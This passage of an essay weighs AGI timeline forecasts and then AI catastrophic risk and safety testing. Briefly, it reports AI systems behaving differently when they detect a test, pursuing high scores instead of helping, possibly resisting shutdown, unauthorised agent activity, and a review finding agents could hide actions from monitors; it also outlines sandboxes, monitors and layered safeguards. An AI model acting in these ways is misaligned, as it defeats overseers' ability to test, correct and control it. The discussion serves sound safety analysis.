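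Hans Moravec made the opposite error in AI. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI by 2010, based on when computers would match his estimate of the brain's processing power. Computers reached his figure in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent writer on AI risk, thinks all such forecasts are flawed because we don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first AGI will use it. As he puts it, "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock." He points out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to appear once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

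Cotra answers that computation and understanding can partly replace each other. With enough computation, people who had no idea how to build a mind could rerun evolution until one appeared, and better ideas reduce the computation needed. Alexander imagines the Victorian replying that one could, in principle, stand a very long ship on its end and climb into space.

The ship analogy is a weaker objection to forecasts based on what AI systems can do. A longer ship is no better at leaving the Earth, but successive AI models have become better at many of the things people want from AGI, and METR's time horizons measure one of those abilities directly. Such a trend can still flatten. In a comment that Alexander quotes, Mark Xu suggests that each method benefits from more computation within a certain range, and that the gains shrink beyond it. The overall trend continues at the same rate only if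 researchers keep finding the next method in time. They have done so in recent years, which is a reason to expect more progress over the next few. It is a much weaker reason to trust a predicted date twenty years away, and it doesn't show where on the trend human level lies.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) when most members of its panel would agree that AGI exists. Under the institute's definition, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the professional.

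The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The survey's main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

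| Forecast | Event | Probability and date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, assuming it comes before 2100 | 25 per cent by 2039, 50 by 2050, 75 by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 50 per cent by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every task | 50 per cent by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every occupation | 50 per cent by 2098 |
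| One author of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Automated Coder | 60 per cent by January 2030, 80 by January 2035 |

The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI will come before 2100. Multiplying by this gives a rough overall forecast of 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

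The panel's forecasts have tended to be too cautious where they can now be checked. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2040. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof seems to have met that condition in September 2026. In spring 2026 the experts expected the longest time horizon at 80 per cent reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and METR reported one of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Both results came early, but neither refutes the panel, since a 60 per cent chance by 2040 leaves room for success in 2026.

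The AI Impacts survey is larger but older. The group invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, about 10 per cent replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less. The researchers' median date for human-level AI was 45 years ahead in 2016 and 18 years ahead in 2024. This departs from Platt's law, an old joke among forecasters that human-level AI is always thirty years away.

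The survey's dates for automating all tasks and all occupations differ by 56 years, even though occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in the questions' wording may explain part of it. A gap this large shows that researchers have no firm date in mind, so no single number from the survey is very reliable.

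The AI Futures Project works from a trend. In its simplest model, AI now makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20:

months remaining = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1)/(2 − 1)] ≈ 21

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. If the present speed-up is only 1.04, the lowest figure the group considers plausible, the answer is 44 months, or spring 2030. The date moves by only two years because the model assumes exponential growth throughout, and the ship example should make us doubt that assumption.

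The group also tried two other methods, based on revenue and on time horizons. Its leader, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, got nearly the same date from all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. But he supplied the estimates for all three, and the group acknowledges in its update that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Four of Cotra's six biological estimates also agreed, all falling within twenty years of 2050. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), based on Alexander's follow-up essay, says a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. The experts on the institute's panel evidently disagree, since their median was 2050.

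The AI Futures forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible and that governments don't intervene to slow it. They can also shift quickly. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that in one quarterly update, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

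Researchers can think that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough and still expect it soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small survey from October 2026, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. It defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for. About 66 per cent thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52 per cent thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. Since these figures add up to 118 per cent, at least 18 per cent of the researchers must have held both views.

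How much should the dispute about theory affect a forecast? Suppose that AGI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2035 if trial and measurement are enough, and a 5 per cent chance if someone has to find a theory first. These figures are only for illustration. If q is the probability that the theory has to come first, the overall chance is:

0.05q + 0.6(1 − q)

At q = 0.5 this is about 33 per cent. It falls below 10 per cent only if q exceeds 0.91. The sceptic therefore needs to be nearly certain that a theory must come first, and the history of engines, aeroplanes and AI doesn't justify that much confidence.

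### If the theory has to come first

The dispute also matters for catastrophic risk. If nobody can build AGI without a theory of intelligence, we probably have more time to prepare, and its builders would understand it. They might be able to predict a machine's behaviour before switching it on, much as a starship designer can calculate the fuel for a voyage before anyone builds the ship.

This is a reason for some comfort, but a theory could arrive suddenly and quickly lead to a machine. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded less than seven years later. They understood the bomb well enough to make it work, but that understanding didn't determine what governments would do with it. A theory of how to build a mind might also explain little about how to give it aims that people could live with.

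AI could also do great damage before anyone builds AGI. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and the concentration of power, and judged 18 of them more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counts a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is a fairly low bar. Still, a 10 per cent chance over five years is intolerable under many systems of risk governance.

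### "Grown, not crafted"

If AGI can be built without a theory of intelligence, it may arrive sooner, in systems that nobody can explain. That makes the lack of theory a reason for concern. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they describe modern AI systems as grown, not crafted.

A rocket engineer knows what each part is for, but nobody chose what each parameter of a trained network does. Training favours systems that behave well by the developers' measure, but many different aims could produce the same good behaviour during training. A system whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to get high scores might act identically until the second finds a way to get high scores without helping.

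Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to show how far a creature's goals can drift from what it was selected for. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sweet food because such food supplied energy, but people now make sweeteners that supply almost none. Someone who knew only that evolution selects for reproduction could hardly have predicted this. A highly capable AI might likewise pursue something its developers never intended once it has options it lacked in training, and by then people might be unable to stop it. According to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), the book also claims that an AI able to rewrite itself will end up with different goals from those its developers gave it.

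The argument gives a good reason to worry about powerful systems that nobody understands, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim in the book's title. If we can't tell what a system will want, we can't be sure that its aims will be lethal. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a powerful enough system pursuing almost any aim would use up resources that people need to live. This would be convincing if training picked aims at random, but models learn from human writing and developers reward behaviour that people approve of. Nobody knows whether this makes the models' aims safe enough, and we have no theory for working it out.

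Researchers' estimates of the danger vary widely. In the AI Impacts survey, the median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. About a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. An earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, also mentioned by IDM, produced an estimate of around 3 per cent for extinction from AI this century. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg estimated the risk before 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

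Some researchers in the same Nordic survey said that too little is known to give any estimate. Geoffrey Hinton agrees that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but calls a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade not unreasonable. These numbers are opinions about something that has never happened, and readers can reasonably distrust them all. But the risk may be real even if nobody can estimate it, and governments still have to decide what developers may do.

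### Testing without a theory

The most practical reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that people often make things safe enough without fully understanding them. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still can't completely explain how they cause unconsciousness. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane only discovered how it works in 1971. We rely on such medicines because people have tested them and watched for side effects.

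The statistics of a trial need no biology. Suppose n patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. If the true rate of that harm is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent when p is more than about:

3/n

After 3,000 patients without a case, we can be 95 per cent confident that the harm affects at most about one patient in 1,000.

Developers can test AI models in the same way, but the result is harder to rely on. The calculation assumes that conditions after the trial resemble those during it. A tablet has the same chemistry in a trial and at home, but a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. Scale also makes testing harder, because a model that performs a million tasks a day with a failure rate of one in 1,000 fails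 1,000 times a day. Showing that a disastrous failure happens less than once in a billion tasks would take about three billion realistic tests with no such failure.

Medicine also relies on learning from harm. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 babies before companies withdrew it in the early 1960s, and governments then demanded better testing. This kind of correction works only if people can still withdraw the product. People can withdraw most AI systems, so the comparison with medicines is good for those. It is weakest for the systems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares, which might resist being switched off.

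AI developers have therefore begun to borrow the safety case from other dangerous industries. Britain required offshore operators to submit one after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough even to develop.

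A developer could argue that its system is too weak to do serious harm, but this becomes less plausible as models improve. The developer could also argue that the system wouldn't try to do harm, but this is the argument that most requires understanding the model's aims. The remaining option is to argue that safeguards would stop the system if it did try.

OpenAI now relies heavily on such safeguards during training. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, but that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" (alignment means giving a system the aims its developers intend). It trains its most advanced models in isolated environments called sandboxes, without live internet access, and uses monitors to check their reasoning and actions. It also has teams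 of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes.

Governments are asking for evidence too. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. The California law requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to explain how their models work internally.

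Several layers of protection can be much safer than one if they fail independently. Suppose a sandbox fails to contain one escape attempt in 100 and a monitor misses one in 100. If the failures are unrelated, only one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But if the attempts clever enough to get past the sandbox can also get past the monitor, the figure could be close to one in 100. A developer can't find out which is true by testing each layer alone, so someone has to attack the whole system at once.

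METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, tried something like this in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. In October 2026 they reported several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, though the reviewers had not checked the fixes. The reviewers found the weaknesses without a theory of how the agents think, which supports the case for testing, but they can't tell from their findings how many they missed.
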